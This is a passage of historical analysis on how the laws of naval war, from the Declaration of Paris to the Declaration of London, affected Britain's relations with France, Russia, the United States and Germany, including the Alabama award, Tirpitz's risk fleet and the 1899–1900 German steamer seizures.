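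There is little direct evidence of what Russian ministers believed. Frei covers 1904 mainly from British files, which show what the British government feared and demanded but contain no Russian equivalent of Drouyn's letters or Aube's articles. Russia's government could have planned on British vulnerability and given no weight to British promises, or it could have believed the promises but thought them unimportant because its quarrels with Britain were about Constantinople and central Asia. Its conduct is consistent with either explanation.

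### Why the hostility faded

Within three years of that dispute Britain had settled its main quarrels with both powers. It signed the Entente Cordiale, a set of agreements with France, in April 1904 and a convention with Russia in August 1907. If the laws of naval war had reassured either power, we should expect to see the effect in this period.

The timing of Britain's settlements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907 is evidence against the idea that British legal restraint produced them. The Declaration of Paris was already in force during the crisis of 1878, the rice dispute and the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France nearly went to war over a post on the upper Nile. Its terms did not change for half a century, so it cannot by itself explain why relations suddenly improved at the end of that period. The Declaration of London, which offered much more, came only in 1909, after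 both settlements. Russia reached its agreement with Britain three years after Russian warships had sunk British merchantmen.

The terms of the agreements point to other causes. In 1904 France accepted Britain's position in Egypt, Britain accepted French ambitions in Morocco, and the two settled old disputes over Newfoundland fisheries, Siam and west Africa. In 1907 Britain and Russia divided Persia into zones of influence and settled their rivalry in Afghanistan and Tibet. Neither agreement dealt with contraband or the capture of merchant ships. Defeat by Japan and a revolution at home had left Russia too weak to compete with Britain in Asia. France had learned at Fashoda that its fleet was unfit to oppose the British. According to Études marines, that humiliation ended the Jeune École.

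Fear of Germany also encouraged Britain's agreements with France and Russia, though its importance changed over time. In 1904 the colonial bargain alone gave France and Britain enough reason to sign. Germany's challenge to France in Morocco the following year brought the two countries closer to a partnership, and by 1907 concern about Germany was also part of the British case for an agreement with Russia.

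Law did play a modest part. France and Britain signed an arbitration treaty in October 1903, though it exempted any dispute that touched their vital interests, independence or honour. The agreement of 1904 also contained two legal limits that mattered to navies. Britain accepted an international convention on free passage through the Suez Canal, and both countries promised to allow no fortifications on the Moroccan coast near Gibraltar. In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to the Pacific fired on British trawlers in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. An international commission of inquiry, a procedure that came from the Hague conference of 1899, gave both governments a way to avoid war. It helped by providing a means of establishing the facts after an accident, without either side having to believe a promise about the next war.

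French opinion changed gradually. Brongniart finished the preface to his defence of privateering in October 1903, and he expected readers to object to its timing. He answered that on the day the French president entered London on a state visit, the people of Saint-Malo were putting up a statue to Robert Surcouf, their most famous raider of British ships. After the ententes, though, France and Russia had less reason to want British restraint at sea, because German trade was now the Royal Navy's most likely target.

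## The United States, 1856 to 1914

In July 1856 the American Secretary of State, William Marcy, refused an invitation to join the Declaration of Paris, although his country had long demanded three of its four rules. In April 1912 the Senate consented to the Declaration of London. Americans had once seen this kind of British promise as a threat, but they came to see it as useful, mostly after 1895.

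### A bargain aimed at American privateers

In the 1850s the United States had the world's second-largest merchant fleet and a small navy. It expected to rely on privateers in a war with Britain, as it had in the War of 1812. Yeneroğlu and Budak (2024), in *American Foreign Policy and the Maritime Declaration of Paris (1856)*, cite estimates that privateers took more than a thousand British ships in that war, while the American navy took about 250. Americans remembered the privateers as a success, although the British took 1,407 American vessels and blockaded the whole Atlantic coast.

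Jan Martin Lemnitzer calls the Declaration of Paris a package deal in *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* (2013). Britain accepted wider rights for neutral traders, reversing centuries of its own practice, in return for the end of privateering. Lemnitzer's book treats the Declaration as a British move against privateering.

The deal was partly a reply to American diplomacy. In 1854 Marcy negotiated a treaty with Russia that made permanent the rule that a neutral flag protects enemy goods. The treaty was open to other states and left privateering lawful. Most of the governments invited to join consulted London, and Britain persuaded them to stay out. In 1855 the Americans offered a similar treaty to France alone. Lemnitzer (2014), *‘Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us’*, describes this as an attempt to split France from Britain. By 1856 Britain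 and the United States were also close to war, after quarrels over Central America and British recruiting on American soil. British ministers began to consider granting the neutral rule permanently if the Americans would accept a ban on privateers. They told the French, who proposed a treaty open to every state.

The terms fit this account. A state had to accept all four rules or none, and the signatories promised to make no later agreement on neutral rights that left out any of the four, so Marcy could no longer get the neutral rule by itself. The ban on privateering also hurt the Americans whether they signed or not. A privateer's owners made money by selling captured ships, and they needed a port and a prize court to do so. Once most maritime states had closed their harbours to privateers, an American captain who took a British ship off Ireland would have had to sail her home across the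 Atlantic, past the British navy.

Other historians have given different reasons for Britain's change of policy, though mostly to explain the temporary concession of 1854. Piggott blamed liberal ideology, Olive Anderson thought the new rule simply suited British trade, and H. W. Malkin pointed to fear of American privateers. Paul Kennedy noted that Britain had little use left for its own privateers because it now owned many of the colonies whose trade they had once raided. These explanations are compatible with a bargain. Clarendon, the Foreign Secretary, said that Britain would abandon its old principle "provided that privateering is abolished", which strongly supports Lemnitzer's reading of 1856.

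### How Washington read it

*‘That Moral League of Nations Against the United States’*, a chapter by Lemnitzer (2014), argues that the treaty's aim was first to isolate the Americans and then to force them to accept the ban on privateering. The title fairly summarises how Washington saw the treaty. Secretary of State Marcy and President Franklin Pierce both said that it favoured countries with large navies. Marcy added that Americans thought a large permanent navy costly and dangerous to liberty, and did not intend to build one just because Europeans had changed the law.

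Marcy imagined a war between two countries with equal trade and very unequal navies. To illustrate his concern with invented numbers, suppose each country has 1,000 merchant ships, one has 100 cruisers and the other has ten, and every cruiser captures three ships. The stronger navy takes 300 ships and the weaker takes 30. If the weaker country can also license 90 privateers that do as well as its cruisers, the losses are equal. The Declaration abolished privateers but let cruisers keep capturing enemy ships.

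Marcy offered to give up privateering if the other powers would also forbid their navies to capture private property, except contraband. James Buchanan, the American minister in London, had suggested much the same to Clarendon in 1854. *Seward and the Declaration of Paris* (Adams, 1912) reprints an 1861 letter in which Buchanan told the British politician Richard Cobden that no American government of the past half-century would have abolished privateering by itself. Britain or France could still have captured American merchant ships, while the United States would have lost its best means of capturing theirs.

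Russia was understandably ready to accept this amendment, because it had signed away the right to use privateers two years after agreeing with Washington to keep privateering lawful.

The amendment embarrassed the British. Hattendorf writes that merchants in Bremen took it up and nearly left Britain isolated instead. Yeneroğlu and Budak, drawing on Lemnitzer's archival work, report that the British cabinet had expected the United States to refuse the Declaration but eventually accept it under pressure from the rest of the world. Only one minister wanted to secure American consent beforehand. Britain would have rejected the amendment, but Buchanan, who became president in March 1857, suspended the talks before it did. According to the naval historian Michael Crawford, Buchanan's stated reason was that the amendment would still have let an enemy blockade American ports. Lemnitzer thinks that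 Buchanan would not have given up privateers until the American fleet was as large as Britain's. Both reasons suggest that he expected little protection from a British signature.

The Americans changed their minds about joining the Declaration of Paris after the Confederacy announced in April 1861 that it would license privateers. A week later Secretary of State William Seward offered to join without any amendment. If the South was still legally part of the United States, the Declaration's ban on privateering would cover Southern privateers too. *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation* follows the talks to their collapse that August, when Seward dropped the offer because the Foreign Secretary, Lord Russell, insisted on stating in writing that Britain was promising nothing that affected the American conflict. Russell insisted on this because Britain had recognised the South as a belligerent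 and could not treat its privateers as pirates.

Henry Adams, the son and secretary of the American minister in London, later accused Russell of stalling on purpose. In an essay of 1891 he argued that Britain wanted to keep the United States out of the treaty so that it could go back to seizing enemy goods in neutral ships after the war. He wrote that an American minister had to assume Britain would revive its old claims "at the first convenient opportunity". His brother Charles had once taken a similar view, but rejected Henry's conclusions after going back over the records for his paper of 1912. Russell had a respectable legal reason for what he did, so Henry's essay is poor evidence of a British plot. It is better evidence of American distrust, since a man who had watched the talks from inside the legation thought Britain would keep the rule on neutral ships only while that suited it.

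### What Britain bought for $15.5 million

Confederate privateering soon failed for lack of open ports, and the South turned to warships that its agents bought in Britain. The most destructive, the *Alabama*, left the Mersey in July 1862 while British officials were still deciding whether to detain her. She took more than sixty Northern merchant ships, and the American government held Britain responsible. In 1869 Senator Charles Sumner went further and argued that British help had prolonged the war, which implied a bill of some $2 billion. Some Americans thought Britain could settle the claim by ceding Canada.

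The Treaty of Washington of May 1871 sent the dispute to five arbitrators in Geneva. Britain expressed regret in the treaty for the *Alabama*'s escape and accepted three rules on the duties of neutrals. A neutral government must use "due diligence" to stop anyone from fitting out a warship in its territory against a country with which it is at peace, and to stop such a ship from leaving. It must not let either side in a war use its ports as a naval base or to take on more arms or men. It must also use due diligence to prevent people under its authority from breaking these rules. Britain denied that the rules had all been law in 1862, but it agreed to let the arbitrators judge its conduct as if they had been.

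The American lawyers used Britain's own words in their case. One part of it, the U.S. State Department's *Wherein Great Britain failed to perform its duties as a neutral*, quotes a British complaint about the "unwarrantable practice" of building ships in Britain for use against a friendly state. The lawyers also cited the failed talks of 1861 as an example of British unfriendliness. The arbitrators excluded Sumner's kind of claim, but in September 1872 they ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and two other cruisers. Britain paid the sum, which came to about £3.2 million, or roughly a third of its annual naval spending at the time.

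Unlike the Declaration of Paris, the award therefore imposed a large and immediate cost on Britain. If expensive acts reassure rivals and signed promises alone do not, American attitudes to Britain should have improved after 1872 in ways that they had not after 1856.

Relations between Britain and the United States did improve in one respect, because the end of the quarrel over the *Alabama* removed a possible cause of war. The United States also accepted a loss under the treaty that settled the quarrel. In 1878 it paid Britain $5.5 million, with much grumbling, after a commission ruled on the value of Canadian fishing rights.

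But Americans could learn little from the payment about how Britain would behave in a war of its own. Britain had paid for failing to detain the *Alabama* while it was neutral. That gave an American exporter no assurance that a British cruiser wouldn't stop his ship when Britain was at war.

Britain also had selfish reasons to pay. It had the largest merchant fleet in the world, and if neutrals could lawfully let raiders like the *Alabama* sail, Britain's next enemy could buy them in American ports. The new rules gave Britain grounds to object. In May 1878, when war with Russia seemed near, an MP asked about steamers bought in the United States by agents reportedly acting for Russia. According to Hansard, the Attorney General replied by citing the neutral duties in the Treaty of Washington. This protection would have been worth £3.2 million to Britain even if it meant to plunder American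 trade in a future war, which limits what the United States could infer from the payment about British intentions.

Washington also had reason to doubt how firmly Britain held to the 1856 Declaration of Paris. In April 1875 critics of the Declaration forced a debate in the Commons. One complaint was that a recent conference on land warfare had been a scheme to "entangle this country into a confirmation of the declaration of Paris". The critics lost by 261 votes to 36, but the American minister warned in a dispatch, which the State Department published, that the vote did not show how opinion was really divided.

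Americans still planned for war with Britain. In 1890 Alfred Thayer Mahan, the naval officer whose book on sea power appeared that year, drew up one such plan. According to Crawford, it relied mainly on arming every American ship fast enough to raid commerce, so that the British would scatter their fleet to hunt the raiders and the American battle fleet could attack what was left. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland threatened to resist Britain by force over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. The two governments tried to ease tensions with a general arbitration treaty in 1897, but the Senate rejected it. The *Alabama* award had removed a grievance and given both countries practice in settling disputes, but 25 years later the Senate still would not trust arbitration as a general rule.

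### Mahan's case for British freedom of action

The American policy of exempting private property at sea from capture was older than the Declaration of Paris and continued after most of the reasons for it had gone. Crawford traces it to Benjamin Franklin, who thought that merchants served all of mankind and that armies and navies should leave them alone. Later Americans added that armies already spared private property on land, at least in principle. The policy also rested on the calculation that a country with many merchant ships and few warships would lose more than it gained if both sides captured merchant ships.

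At the Hague conference of 1899, the American delegates proposed making private property at sea immune from capture, but several great powers declined to discuss it. President Theodore Roosevelt revived the idea in 1903, and in April 1904 Congress passed a resolution asking for an international agreement.

By then the American merchant fleet had shrunk while the navy had grown, and some officers wanted to keep the right to capture enemy merchant shipping. Mahan told Roosevelt in December 1904 that "the question is one of expediency" and that a rule made for a weak country no longer suited a strong one. He argued that a merchant's cargo might be private, but the income from it helped his government fight. He also argued that capturing it was more humane than killing sailors and made the whole population feel the effects of a war.

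Mahan also argued that making private property immune from capture at sea would remove one of the main restraints on Germany, the country he feared most. German ships could reach the Atlantic only through the English Channel or around the north of Scotland, and the British navy could close both routes. If Germany attacked Britain or tried to seize territory in the Americas, it therefore risked losing its overseas trade. Mahan wanted Britain to keep this power over Germany because he believed that British and American interests now broadly coincided.

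The General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised the Secretary of the Navy, took much the same view in 1906 and advised against the traditional policy, partly because the threat to German shipping helped to keep Germany in check. This almost completely reversed Marcy's position. He had wanted to stop British cruisers from capturing merchant ships because he expected the ships to be American, whereas the Board expected them to be German. The Board did not need a British promise of restraint and would have regarded a wider one as a loss.

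The naval officers' support for capture does not by itself prove that they trusted Britain. Rear Admiral Charles Stockton, the navy's leading expert on international law, stressed in 1907 that pressure on an enemy's food supply could end a war. Britain, unlike the United States, depended on imported food, so his argument would have applied to a war against Britain as well as to one fought alongside it.

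The government overruled them. Elihu Root, by then Secretary of State, instructed the American delegates to the Hague conference of 1907 to press for immunity, telling them that "no balancing of the chances of probable loss or gain" should outweigh the principle. Crawford instead attributes the decision to the government's reluctance to look inconsistent by suddenly giving up a policy it had defended for so long. The proposal won 21 votes to 11, but Britain did not vote for it, and it went no further.

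The navy had also briefly tried restraint itself. In June 1900 it adopted a code of naval warfare that Stockton had drafted, without waiting for other countries to do the same. Officers who reviewed the code in 1903 found that it would restrict American forces in a war with an enemy that had accepted no such limits. The Navy Department withdrew it in February 1904 but kept it as a basis for negotiation. American officers thus judged a one-sided promise unsafe to keep, which was also a reason not to rely too heavily on another country's.

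### The Senate and the Declaration of London

Because the Declaration of London left the right of capture alone, the Americans did not have to choose between Root's position and Mahan's. The United States expected to be neutral in a European war, when the Declaration's protections for raw cotton and for food shipped through Rotterdam would help its farmers. American protests after August 1914 show that these protections had little effect in practice.

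On 24 April 1912 the Senate consented to ratification. Scott reprints the address that Root, now a senator, gave on the Declaration the next day. Root said there was "no more fruitful source of international controversy" than the rights of neutrals and belligerents in a naval war. He recalled that British interference with American shipping had led to the War of 1812, and that the claims arising from the Civil War had put "no slight strain upon the temper and good sense of both nations". Many people on both sides, he said, would have preferred war to concession. He compared an international prize court to a town's fire regulations, because it would stop a war between two countries from spreading to their neighbours.

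Root also hoped that the court for captured ships would become a broader court. In 1909 the United States had proposed that the same judges hear any dispute a signatory brought to them, but the plan could not proceed until governments ratified the prize court. The Americans had reservations about foreign judges too. To avoid constitutional difficulties, the powers had agreed that a state could have a captured-ship case heard afresh at The Hague, so that international judges would not overrule its own courts.

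The Senate's vote is weak evidence of trust in Britain. A neutral exporter most wants clear rules and an outside court when it expects the strongest navy to misbehave. Root wanted the court because neutrals did not accept the verdicts of a captor's own judges. The vote also committed the United States to very little, since the House of Lords had rejected the British bill four months earlier. Still, no major party in Washington now called the code a British trap, as Marcy and Buchanan might have.

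### Why the Americans stopped fearing Britain

Britain's relations with the United States, like those with France and Russia, improved while the maritime rules were not changing. They improved fairly quickly in the decade after the Venezuelan crisis, when Britain gave way to the United States on one Western Hemisphere question after another.

In the Venezuelan dispute Britain agreed to arbitrate. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to an equal share in any canal across Central America and let the United States build and control one alone. In 1903 the British judge on the Alaska boundary tribunal sided with the Americans against Canada. From late 1904 the Admiralty brought most of its warships home from American waters and cut back its bases at Halifax and Esquimalt, and by 1906 the last British garrisons had left Canada.

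These acts reassured the United States in ways the maritime agreements could not. The canal treaty and the Alaskan settlement removed sources of conflict, and the recall of ships and troops made a British attack harder to mount. American planners could also see that a squadron had left, whereas they could not check whether Britain would keep a promise about neutral ships.

Shared worry about Germany came next in importance. American officers disliked the behaviour of a German squadron at Manila during the war with Spain in 1898. When Britain and Germany blockaded Venezuela as equal partners over unpaid debts in the winter of 1902 to 1903, Americans were angry mostly at Germany. This suggests that many Americans had already begun to treat the two countries differently. Fear of Germany then gave Mahan and the General Board a reason to want a strong British navy, which British withdrawal alone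 would not have given them.

Britain's withdrawal and the German threat overlap as causes, because Britain brought its ships home partly to face Germany. But Britain made its first concessions earlier, when its ministers worried at least as much about France, Russia and the war in South Africa. The withdrawal therefore did more than the German threat to settle Britain's quarrel with the United States. The German threat mainly brought the two countries closer to partnership after the quarrel was settled.

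Law ranks third among the reasons relations improved, and most of its contribution came from arbitration. The Geneva award gave both governments a precedent for losing a case without going to war, and they used similar methods over Venezuela and Alaska. The maritime codes did much less. The Declaration of Paris made relations worse at first, and the Declaration of London came when the two countries were already friendly. American views of Britain in 1912 would probably have been much the same without it. They would have been far cooler if Britain had still claimed half of the canal and kept a strong fleet in the Caribbean.

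## Germany's navy laws and the steamer seizures of 1899 to 1900

By the 1890s Germany relied on imports to feed its people and supply its factories, and ships from the Atlantic had to pass the British Isles. Germany probably had more to lose than France or Russia if Britain ignored the rules of 1856. Yet for its first 25 years the imperial navy gave little thought to protecting Germany from Britain. Its planners expected to fight France, and perhaps Russia, while Britain stayed neutral.

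### When Britain was the useful neutral

Two army generals ran the navy from 1872 to 1888, first Albrecht von Stosch and then Leo von Caprivi. They wanted it to prevent landings, stop enemy warships from shelling coastal towns and make a close blockade difficult. Hobson calls this way of thinking the Prussian school because its theorists borrowed heavily from the Prussian army. Alfred Stenzel, who taught strategy at the naval academy, copied whole sentences from the military philosopher Carl von Clausewitz, replacing soldiers with crews and ships.

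Caprivi, who became Chancellor in 1890, worried that a long war would leave the army short of food. The historian Dirk Bönker, summarizing Hobson's later and longer book on German sea power in a review for the journal Connections, writes that German planners of Caprivi's time saw that maritime law and the interests of neutrals such as Britain would sharply limit what France and Russia could do to German trade.

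If France and Germany were at war, the neutral flag would protect American wheat on a British steamer bound for Hamburg unless France declared food contraband, as it had declared rice in 1885. France would then face protests from Britain, which had the world's largest navy and whose shipowners would be losing money. France could instead blockade Hamburg, but it would have to keep warships off the German coast, where the German fleet could attack them. Because the law helped protect imports carried in neutral ships, Germany needed only enough warships to break up a close blockade.

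Caprivi did not expect this to solve the whole problem. In 1893 he told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that a western naval power could stay away from the coast and close the entrances to the North Sea instead. He thought German merchant ships would then have to rely on their speed to get home.

In 1894 Alfred Tirpitz, then chief of staff at the navy's High Command, worked out how large the fleet should be. His Service Memorandum IX starts from the premise that, at sea, a weaker fleet can refuse to fight by staying in harbour. The stronger side must then spread out its ships to control the sea, while keeping enough together to win if the enemy comes out. Tirpitz concluded from the history of sailing fleets that an attacker needed to be at least a third stronger than the defender.

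This gave the navy a target it could reach. Germany had to be able to beat the French northern fleet or the Russian Baltic fleet before the two could join, so its fleet needed to be about a third stronger than the larger of them. Tirpitz's memorandum proposed 17 battleships, with supporting cruisers and torpedo boats. France and Russia became formal allies that year and were building quickly, so Hobson thinks the request was reasonable. The minister responsible for naval construction ignored the proposal.

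### Tirpitz changes the enemy

Tirpitz gave up and asked for a transfer early in 1895. By the end of that year he was arguing for a bigger fleet on new grounds, some of them from Mahan's books on sea power. He now claimed that a fleet made other countries more accommodating even in peacetime. In February 1896 he admitted to Stosch that Germany's position in a war with Britain would be almost hopeless. But he also believed that two or three modern squadrons would suddenly persuade the City of London, which he thought really governed Britain, to treat Germany with respect.

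In April 1897 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered a building programme measured against France and Russia. Tirpitz, whom he made head of the Imperial Navy Office that year, told him on 15 June that Britain should be the measure instead. Germany had no overseas bases from which to raid British trade, so it had to rely on a battle fleet "between Helgoland and the Thames". Hobson calls the thinking behind Tirpitz's programme the German school and regards it as much less rational than the Prussian school, because nobody could say how many ships would produce enough political influence.

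German disappointment with British promises plays almost no part in this account. Tirpitz wanted to rescue his career and enlarge the navy, the Kaiser wanted ships of any kind, and much of the middle class wanted an empire and resented Britain. Tirpitz even suggested that the fleet would help draw workers away from socialism. The historians Eckart Kehr and Volker Berghahn later made domestic politics central to their explanations of the fleet, but Hobson thinks Tirpitz was using whatever arguments might get his ships approved. On either view, Germany would still have had its main reasons for building the fleet if Britain had signed a better maritime code.

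Making Britain the enemy also made the law less dependable for Germany. Britain's navy and commercial interests would have backed the rules of 1856 in a war with France, but in a war with Britain some other neutral would have to enforce them.

### How the risk fleet was supposed to work

Germany's first navy law, passed in 1898, fixed the number of ships and required the navy to replace battleships after 25 years. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the Reichstag argued about the new ships and overlooked the replacement clause, which would keep the fleet from shrinking whatever later parliaments wanted. Officially, the fleet was for coastal defence, and against a stronger naval power it could only make sorties from port.

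The second law, of June 1900, doubled the battle fleet. In the preamble Tirpitz's office set out what became known as the risk theory. The argument runs as follows:

1. Britain has commitments all over the world, so it cannot usually bring its whole navy to the North Sea.
2. If it nevertheless attacks with superior force, it will lose so many ships in destroying the German fleet that other powers can threaten its position.
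3. The British government can foresee this, so it will avoid a war with Germany.

Tirpitz drew a further conclusion in private, that Britain would also stand aside while Germany pursued a "great world policy".

The usual aim was a German fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. Under Tirpitz's 1894 rule, an attacker needed to be a third stronger than the defender. Berghahn explained the two-thirds aim as the reverse of this rule, in which a defender seemed to have a chance if he was no more than a third weaker. Hobson points out that these are different ratios. The table applies the 1894 rule to the 60 large ships Germany was on course to have by 1920.

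| British ships facing 60 German ones | British advantage | Strong enough to attack under the 1894 rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 17% | No |
| 80 | 33% | Yes, just |
| 90 | 50% | Yes, with ten to spare |

If Germany has 60 ships and is a third weaker than Britain, Britain has 90. Under Tirpitz's own rule, Britain needs only 80, a third more than Germany. A German fleet two-thirds or even three-quarters the size of Britain's would therefore fail his test.

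A supporter of Tirpitz could reply that, under the risk theory, the German fleet only had to be strong enough to make victory too damaging for Britain, even if Germany lost. In an invented example, Britain loses 40 of its 90 ships in sinking the German fleet, while France and Russia together have 55. The remaining 50 British ships would be outnumbered, so a prudent British government might decide not to start the war.

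That reply holds only if France and Russia are hostile to Britain, and by 1907 both had settled their main quarrels with it. It also depends on a battle. If the British fleet closes the exits from the North Sea instead of seeking battle, Britain loses hardly any ships, and Germany has to choose between attacking a stronger fleet and staying in port. Tirpitz had seen this difficulty in June 1897. In notes for his meeting with the Kaiser, he imagined the German fleet waiting for an enemy who did not come while France cut off at least two-thirds of Germany's imports, but he wrote that this was "not my business."

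It is also hard to see how the fleet could have won concessions in peacetime. The historian Paul Kennedy asked whether it was supposed to sail closer to Britain whenever the two countries quarrelled over a colony. Tirpitz may have hoped eventually to build a fleet as large as Britain's, which would have made military sense, but he could hardly expect Britain to do nothing in response.

### Could Germany have relied on neutrals?

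Hobson argues in the later book that Germany could instead have relied, in a war with Britain, on maritime law and on every neutral trader's interest in resisting the strongest navy. Bönker, in Connections, finds it "less than helpful" to call the Germans misguided for failing to see this. He also thinks Hobson exaggerates the break between the two schools, since Tirpitz and his fellow strategist Curt von Maltzahn saw none.

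Bönker is right that distrust was reasonable. Britain's conduct in a major war was still untested, and the neutrals best able to resist Britain were France, Russia and the United States. France and Russia were allied against Germany, so a German officer would not have wanted his country's food to depend on them. The United States had threatened Britain over Venezuela only two years earlier, but its navy was still much smaller than Britain's.

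Some evidence also supports Hobson's view. In 1854 concern for neutrals helped push Britain into its original concession, and in 1904 Russia gave way over contraband when a powerful neutral objected. These cases show that a belligerent had to take neutrals seriously, but they don't prove that neutrals could have restrained Britain in a war it feared losing.

Even if Tirpitz was right not to rely on neutrals to keep Germany supplied in wartime, his risk fleet could not do it either. By his own calculations, it could not stop a stronger navy from controlling the sea. Distrust of British promises therefore does not justify the fleet he chose, and would have been a better reason to store grain.

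The risk theory also relied on neutrals more than Tirpitz admitted. Maltzahn taught that a weaker fleet should accept a "defensive battle", in which it lost but did so much damage that the enemy had to leave the war, perhaps from fear of neutral powers. Caprivi's generation had counted on neutrals to protect their own trade, whereas Tirpitz and Maltzahn counted on them to take advantage of a weakened Britain. After the ententes of 1904 and 1907, France and Russia were unlikely to turn on Britain in this way, but American merchants still wanted to sell to both sides in any war.

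### The *Bundesrath*

During the Boer War, Germans could see how Britain treated neutral shipping. Many of the Boer republics' supplies came by rail from Lourenço Marques, on Delagoa Bay in Portuguese East Africa. Britain could not blockade this neutral port, so its cruisers stopped ships on their way there and searched them for contraband.

On 5 December 1899 Rear Admiral Sir Robert Harris reported that the *Bundesrath*, a German mail steamer, had left Aden for Delagoa Bay. He suspected she was carrying ammunition but had not found any, and he believed some of her passengers were going to fight for the Boers. The cruiser *Magicienne* captured her and brought her into Durban on 29 December for a prize court to examine.

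The German ambassador in London, Count Hatzfeldt, demanded her release on 4 January 1900. He argued that goods travelling between neutral ports could not be contraband, whatever they were. He quoted the British Admiralty's own prize manual, according to which the ship's destination determines the destination of the goods.

The Foreign Office asked the Law Officers, the government's chief legal advisers, what to reply. On 8 January they answered that the manual did not state the law correctly for this case (Law Officers 1900). Its rule had been adequate for Britain's past wars, but not for a war against a country that could be reached only through a neutral port and along a short railway. Britain could take contraband if the Boers owned it, or if it was really on its way to them, when the cruiser seized it. Britain could not ordinarily take contraband honestly addressed to a neutral merchant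 in Lourenço Marques, even though the merchant might later sell it to the Boers.

This applied the doctrine of continuous voyage to contraband. Germany was quoting a British manual, but the Law Officers had some foreign support for the doctrine. They cited French and Italian court decisions and a legal code by Johann Kaspar Bluntschli, a Swiss jurist who had taught at the German university of Heidelberg.

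Britain broke no treaty by taking this position, since the Declaration of Paris left the point open. But it had published a rule in a manual for its own captains and then refused to let Germany rely on it. The Prime Minister, Lord Salisbury, told the Germans that the manual was only general guidance for officers. A German reader could have concluded that Britain would reinterpret any rule that proved inconvenient in a war.

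Meanwhile British officers had stopped two more German mail steamers. They detained the *General* at Aden on 4 January and unloaded part of her cargo to search it. On 6 January the cruiser *Thetis* brought the *Herzog* into Durban, although London had ordered five days earlier that no other German mail steamer be arrested on suspicion alone.

The government's lawyers were much less willing to defend the search of the *General* at Aden. On the day they upheld the seizure of the *Bundesrath*, they advised that captors had no right to unload cargo themselves. They also advised that if the German account of the *General* was accurate, Britain should release her at once, apologise and pay compensation. The *General* was already free to leave by then, and the *Herzog* was released the next day. The *Bundesrath* was held until about 18 January, when the court released her because the search had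 found no contraband.

Britain accepted in principle that it owed compensation, and offered arbitration for any claims the two sides could not settle. It agreed to stop searching ships at Aden or anywhere as far from the fighting, and to stop searching German mail steamers on suspicion alone for the time being. It did not give up the doctrine of continuous voyage. Bernhard von Bülow, the German foreign secretary, told the Reichstag on 19 January that Germany reserved the right to raise the question again. He conceded that not every country accepted the German view.

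The affair therefore gave Germans evidence on both sides. Britain had stretched its claims, but it backed down over the ships themselves within three weeks when a strong neutral protested. That retreat fits Hobson's argument better than Tirpitz's. But it was also easy to make, because the search had found nothing and Britain did not want another enemy while it was struggling in South Africa. Britain would be under much greater pressure in a war with Germany, which would then be the enemy rather than the neutral making the complaint.

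### What the seizures did for the second navy law

German newspapers and politicians paid more attention to the insult than to the settlement. Hamburg merchants demanded protection for German trade, and the government could reply that it had a navy bill ready. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Boxer Rebellion in China and the tensions of the Boer War helped Tirpitz get the bill passed in June 1900. The law provided for 38 battleships, including eight small coastal ones that the navy could later replace with full-sized ships.

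At most, the seizures made it easier to pass a fleet expansion that was already planned. In 1899, before the *Magicienne* stopped any ships, Tirpitz had proposed to the Kaiser that Germany double its fleet. The government had also started preparing public opinion. In his memoirs, *Denkwürdigkeiten*, Bülow dates his Reichstag speech about whether Germany would be the hammer or the anvil to 11 December 1899, more than two weeks before the *Bundesrath* reached Durban.

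According to a popular story, Tirpitz suggested that the Kaiser decorate the British officer who captured the *Bundesrath*, because the capture had helped the navy bill. The story is unconfirmed, and it fits the political situation so neatly that someone may have embellished it.

Battleships in the North Sea could not have protected a steamer off southern Africa. Germany would have needed cruisers and somewhere overseas to refuel them. But Tirpitz's memoirs confirm that the Reichstag left out six of the large cruisers he wanted in 1900, and that he had to ask for them again in 1906. Members who were angry about the *Bundesrath* had therefore funded battleships that would stay near home while refusing some of the cruisers that might have sailed to Delagoa Bay.

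### The fear of another Copenhagen

Once Germany began to build a navy against Britain, it had a new reason to fear a British attack. In September 1807 Britain feared that Napoleon would seize neutral Denmark's fleet. It demanded that the Danes hand over their ships, bombarded Copenhagen when they refused, and took the fleet. A century later Germans worried that Britain would do the same to them. The historian Jonathan Steinberg called this fear the Copenhagen complex.

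The danger followed from the risk theory, because a fleet that would deter Britain when complete could not do so while it was half built. In those years Britain had a growing reason to destroy the fleet and would still lose little by trying. Tirpitz's planners called this period the danger zone, and nobody knew exactly when it would end.

The fear became acute in 1904. Japan opened its war with Russia that February by attacking the Russian fleet at Port Arthur without declaring war. In June the Kaiser proudly showed his ships to King Edward VII at Kiel. In *England and the German Fleet*, a chapter of his memoirs, Tirpitz (1920) recalls disliking the looks exchanged by the king and the head of the Admiralty. Sir John Fisher became Britain's senior admiral in October and then concentrated more of the fleet in home waters. In a speech in February 1905, Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty,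 said, by Tirpitz's account, that the navy could strike before the other side had read in the papers that war had begun.

German anxiety had some basis. Fisher later claimed that he had suggested to the king that Britain seize the German fleet, as it had seized the Danish fleet in 1807. The king rejected the idea, and there is no sign that the cabinet adopted it, but Germans could not know that. Early in 1907 a rumour that Fisher was coming caused a brief panic in Kiel. By Steinberg's account, some parents there kept their children home from school.

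Tirpitz had an obvious motive to stress the danger in his memoirs. He was defending himself against the charge that his fleet had helped cause the war, and he argued that it had protected the peace by making an attack on German trade riskier. His claim about 1905 is more believable because it matches what he wrote at the time. Hobson reports that in November 1905 Tirpitz considered asking openly for a fleet of 50 to 60 battleships, but decided against it because he thought Britain would feel forced to destroy the German fleet first.

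So fear of Britain did affect German shipbuilding. Tirpitz kept his aim but pursued it in smaller steps and kept quiet about it. This lowered the immediate risk of provoking Britain, but it also gave the British good reason to distrust German assurances about the size of the fleet.

### What kind of treaty could have helped?

Britain's two maritime declarations protected cargoes and merchant ships, but neither prohibited the sinking of the German battle fleet at anchor.

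In 1907 the powers agreed at The Hague not to begin hostilities without a declaration of war or an ultimatum, but the convention set no minimum delay between the warning and the attack. The Dutch had proposed 24 hours, which the conference did not accept. A government could therefore declare war at midnight and attack at one in the morning. Even if the convention had required a full day's delay, Britain could have broken the rule, and proving the breach would not have restored the victim's fleet.

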